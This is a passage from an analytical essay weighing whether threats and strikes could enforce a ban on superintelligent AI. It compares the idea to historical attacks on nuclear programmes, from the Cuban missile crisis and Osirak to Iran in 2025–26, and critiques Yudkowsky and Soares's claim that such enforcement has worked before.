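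War came closest on 27 October. Without permission from Moscow, a Soviet officer in Cuba ordered his men to shoot down an American spy plane, and the pilot died. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The Americans also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had around 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Schelling had described this danger, that a crisis could lead to a war neither government had chosen.

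Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even, far above the 5% or so that the responding government would accept in the earlier example. He may have exaggerated the odds, but he took a serious risk to remove missiles that gave the Soviet Union less than a decisive advantage. The United States had many times more nuclear weapons, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the missiles hardly changed the balance. The crisis is the best historical evidence that a great power might risk nuclear war to reverse a rival's secret project.

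Several things made Kennedy's threat over the missiles in Cuba easier to carry out than a threat against a data centre would be. Cuba is about 90 miles from Florida, so the US Navy could surround the island without attacking Soviet territory. Photographs of the missile sites convinced other governments. The missiles were easy to remove and count, and American aircrews watched them leave on the decks of Soviet ships. If China switched off an illegal cluster, it couldn't show that no copy of the trained model survived.

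The comparison is less reassuring on timing. The United States discovered the missiles in Cuba about three months after the first shipments of men and equipment left the Soviet Union, and most of the medium-range ones were ready to fire before Khrushchev gave in. Kennedy could still bargain because the missiles didn't disarm the United States. If an ASI project got that far, rival states might have no leverage left.

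After the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

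## What threats and strikes against weapons programmes achieved

When Kennedy acted over Cuba, the Soviet Union had already built the missiles. To enforce a ban on ASI, governments would have to act earlier, against a project that had not yet produced anything dangerous. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen such attacks since 1941 on countries that had no nuclear weapons, beginning with a failed British commando raid on a plant in occupied Norway.

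### When states attack

Most of these attacks came during wars already under way. According to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), only two had come in peacetime by early 2012: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), an earlier statistical study, covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A state was more likely to do either if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly authoritarian, or if the two states' foreign policies clashed. The study found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Governments accepted serious consequences when they thought a rival's bomb would be a major threat to them.

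This supports Katzke and Futerman's argument, which depends on a frightened government being willing to risk a war. But the study is about targets without nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about attacking a country that could destroy the attacker's cities. The expected consequences of attacking also mattered in some individual cases. Fuhrmann reports that India called off a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation abroad.

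Fuhrmann and Kreps found that some attacks slowed the target's weapons programme. These attacks hit programmes that depended on one known site and on foreign suppliers. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that Israel or the United States would attack Iran, partly because neither had fought a direct war with it and partly because its facilities were scattered and perhaps hidden. Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next year. By then Israel had the history of direct conflict with Iran that was missing in 2012, but the sites were still scattered.

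### China in 1963 and 1964

American threats helped start the Chinese nuclear programme. Mao Zedong authorised it in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. A second crisis in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan strengthened Mao's resolve, as Burr and Richelson (2000) describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

President Kennedy dreaded China getting a nuclear bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave his administration a list of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons facilities, but said no method was guaranteed to work. That June, officials at a White House meeting discussed an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites, according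 to the diary of the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, cited in Unredacted (2014). Kennedy also mused about sending "an anonymous airplane". His officials considered a raid by Taiwanese commandos and asked the Soviet Union to join in, but Khrushchev refused.

Several things stopped the United States from attacking China's nuclear facilities. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, concluded by late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. He also warned that an attack might miss some facilities, that China could rebuild the rest, and that acting without the Soviet Union would do heavy political damage. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, still favoured force and wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But in September 1964, with an election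 weeks away, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers, including Bundy, opposed an unprovoked American attack. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the test showed that China had used enriched uranium. A strike on the facilities the analysts thought most important could have left China still able to build the bomb.

This case is weaker evidence about ASI than it first appears. The American plans were secret, so they couldn't have deterred China. The United States could also risk waiting because it expected to remain far stronger than a nuclear-armed China. A government that expected a rival's ASI to leave it defenceless would not have that reason to wait.

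### China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union considered an attack and made sure that China heard about it. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and fighting continued through the summer. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites. A journalist with ties to Soviet intelligence then hinted at such an attack in a London newspaper.

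China took the danger seriously. Its premier, Zhou Enlai, met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September. In October, Chinese leaders left the capital for fear of a surprise attack, and border talks began. The threat was probably the main reason China agreed to talks, but it did not stop the weapons programme. China carried out two more nuclear tests within three weeks of the airport meeting.

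The Soviet Union had several reasons not to attack China. China already had some nuclear weapons, and Soviet planners couldn't be sure of destroying them all. Even a successful strike could have led to a long war with the world's most populous country. The United States made clear that it disapproved. Once China agreed to talk, the Soviet Union also had less to gain from attacking.

The threat also harmed Moscow's interests by helping to push China towards the United States, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. China had been moving military industry into its remote interior since 1964, and it dug a vast cavern near Chongqing for a plutonium plant that it never finished.

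### Iraq and Syria

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their declared facilities and can report a violation to the UN Security Council. The treaty itself sets no penalties and does not authorise force. A member can leave on three months' notice.

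Iraq was a party in good standing to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor and refused to replace it. Many American officials later credited the raid with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier.

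*Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on Iraqi sources, disagrees, concluding that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraqi scientists to take a slower technical route, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on what Saddam would have done with the reactor, which nobody can know. Outsiders knew less about Iraq's nuclear work after the raid, because inspectors had been visiting Osirak but knew nothing about most of what replaced it.

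In the 1991 war, American aircraft damaged some of Iraq's nuclear plants, but many bombs missed and the United States didn't know that some facilities existed. After Iraq's defeat, UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest, backed by the Security Council and heavy sanctions on Iraq. When Iraq obstructed them in January 1993, the United States fired cruise missiles at a uranium enrichment plant that had survived the war. Iraq never restarted its nuclear programme. This is the clearest success for force and inspection together, but Iraq let the inspectors in only because it had lost a war.

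A disastrous false alarm followed. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before another American and British bombing campaign, and stayed away for almost four years. American intelligence agencies came to believe that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no evidence of this, but the United States and its allies invaded the following March. Investigators then established that the programme had ended in 1991.

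Israel's other peacetime raid was a clearer success. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to order a US strike, fearing "severe blowback" from an attack without warning. Hardly any governments condemned Israel. Syria did not retaliate, bulldozed the ruins, perhaps to hide them from inspectors, and is not known to have started again. It had only one such reactor to lose, and its supplier was abroad.

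### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium was false, and the IAEA then demanded wider inspections. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it removed fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of its earlier activities. The fuel held enough plutonium for several bombs.

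In 1994 the United States prepared sanctions against North Korea and considered bombing its reactor complex at Yongbyon. Fuhrmann quotes Defence Secretary William Perry as later saying that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop" the North's nuclear programme. But millions of South Koreans lived within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected enormous casualties. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped restart talks. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

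The danger of war probably helped both sides compromise, but North Korea also received substantial benefits, so the threat alone does not explain the compromise. The freeze lasted about eight years. During that time North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment, which is easier to hide than a reactor.

In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of cheating and stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It claimed it had to give only one more day's notice because the rest of the notice period had already run in 1993. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until after North Korea tested missiles in July 2006. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test that October.

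American forces had overthrown Saddam Hussein in the meantime. North Korea said publicly that Iraq's fate showed why a country needed a powerful deterrent. Seeing the United States enforce disarmament on another country gave a government that already feared attack a reason to build its deterrent faster.

### Iran before the bombs

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, and the Security Council began imposing sanctions four years later. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about a thousand centrifuges there around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. It also built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. American and Israeli leaders repeatedly said they might use force.

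The 2015 nuclear deal did more to limit the programme. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Threats and sanctions probably helped produce the deal, but so did an American concession letting Iran keep a small enrichment programme.

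Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, most of the way to the 90% used in weapons. Iran had learned that complying did not guarantee the promised reward. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on penalties its members can lift.

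### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft attacked Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan nine days later. Trump said the sites had been obliterated, but American military intelligence estimated in an early assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. It also found that Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium beforehand and that the underground halls at Fordow had survived, according to Fortune (2025).

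Later estimates put the damage higher. Before the attacks, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb if it decided to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year. This period starts when Iran decides to build a bomb, so it doesn't shrink as months pass without a decision.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In May, after two months of war and a truce, the estimate was still nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Most American strikes had targeted conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that aircraft could easily destroy. Iran's most valuable material was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. The true delay may be longer, because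 Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists and the loss of their expertise is hard to measure.

The attacks also ended most inspections. Before them, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month but haven't been able to since June 2025. The day before the war, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the morning the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

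A strike can more than double the time needed to build a bomb and still make a secret attempt more likely to succeed, if inspectors lose access as a result. Some invented numbers show how. If inspectors had a 50% chance each month of noticing a dash for a bomb, they would notice about 96% of the time over four and a half months, the middle of the old estimate. If spies and satellites alone had a 10% chance each month, they would notice only about 67% of the time over ten and a half months.

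Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that the head of the IAEA said the memorandum allowed his inspectors in, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them. By mid-November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. Iran told the agency that monitoring could not resume while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

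Trump's threats now centre on Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Cook (2026) notes in *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* that the United States did not attack it in 2025 or in the 2026 campaign. In late November Trump said it would be the target if he struck Iran again, but that a deal was still possible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*.

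Iran's intentions are unclear. On 16 November, Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a weapon. But a former adviser to the supreme leader had just said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion systems. A week later, the head of an Iranian parliamentary committee said that several bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty were ready and awaited a decision by Iran's leaders, RIA Novosti reported. Leaving the treaty would end Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors.

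### Who could hit back

Attackers have mostly chosen countries that could not do them great harm in return.

| Target | How it could hit back | Attacked? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Very little | Yes | Disputed |
| China, 1963–64 | A huge army and a Soviet alliance | No | None |
| China, 1969 | A few nuclear weapons and a huge army | No | None |
| Iraq, 1991 | Short-range missiles | Yes | Permanent, with inspections |
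| North Korea, 1994 | Artillery in range of Seoul | No | About eight years for plutonium, through a deal |
| Syria, 2007 | Missiles, but a much weaker army | Yes | Apparently permanent |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Missiles and a hold on Gulf oil exports | Yes | About six months on the American estimate |

The prospect of a large conventional war, together with doubts about whether a strike would work, was enough to protect China in early 1964, when it had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea in 1994, when it had at most one or two. An American or Chinese data centre would be far better protected than the Chinese and North Korean nuclear sites were then, because its government could retaliate with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

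The threat of heavy retaliation has not always deterred attacks on weapons programmes. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in 1991, even though Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. Iraq was already losing a war, and the missiles missed. The Iran case showed that attackers will sometimes accept heavy retaliation short of nuclear war. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20% of the world's oil, and the United States still threatened further strikes.

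The evidence on great powers is also very thin. The Allies repeatedly attacked Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War, but they were already fighting Germany, which had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann mentions only three occasions when a great power considered attacking the programme of another great power with which it was not at war: American debates about the Soviet Union in the 1950s and about China in the 1960s, and the Soviet plans of 1969. None led to an attack. If great powers at peace carried out half of the attacks they considered, the chance of seeing no attack in three cases would be about one in eight. If they carried out a third, it would be about 30%. So the record should lower a cheat's estimate of r, the chance of a forceful response, but it can't show that r is close to zero.

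This pattern also gives countries a reason to move quickly, because a country is in the most danger while its programme is exposed and unfinished, and becomes safer once it has a weapon. A government secretly building ASI would have the same reason to hide the project and finish it quickly, and would gain even more by succeeding.

### "This method has worked before"

Yudkowsky and Soares use this history to defend military enforcement of an ASI ban. On the If Anyone Builds It website, under the heading "This method has worked before", they write that humanity has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well for eighty years and avoided a large nuclear war. They cite the June 2025 strike on Iran as a recent example of enforcement, and suggest that another eighty years without ASI might be enough.

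There are precedents for using force against weapons programmes, and MIRI's Article XII draws on them, but it is less clear that the method worked. By the American estimate, the strike on Iran added about six months to the time it would need to build a bomb. The strike also left enough uranium for as many as ten bombs unaccounted for, and a second war began eight months later.

Libya provides some evidence that threats can end a weapons programme. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up a secret nuclear programme, and American and British experts removed it. Fear of attack may well have contributed, although Gaddafi also wanted an end to sanctions and had been seeking a settlement for years. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea said this proved that Libya had been wrong to disarm, so his overthrow may have made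 later disarmament agreements harder to reach.

Most of the eighty years of restraint had little to do with bombing. The great majority of countries never tried to build a bomb. The United States got South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes in the 1970s largely by threatening to withdraw its support, a threat it could make only because they were its allies. Avoiding nuclear war also depended on countries not using weapons they already had. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could safely possess ASI, so a treaty against it would have to prevent countries from getting it at all.

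By a standard that allows no exceptions, the nuclear record is a failure. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and four of them either acquired the weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force or never joined it. The world has survived North Korea's bomb, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a single exception to a ban on it would kill everyone.

Their claim is most plausible for a weak country with one large site and no chip factories, facing the United States and China together. That country would resemble Syria in 2007, and the coalition could cut off its supplies as well as bomb it. Stopping a breach by the United States or China would mean using force against a nuclear-armed great power's programme, and no successful example of that supports their claim.
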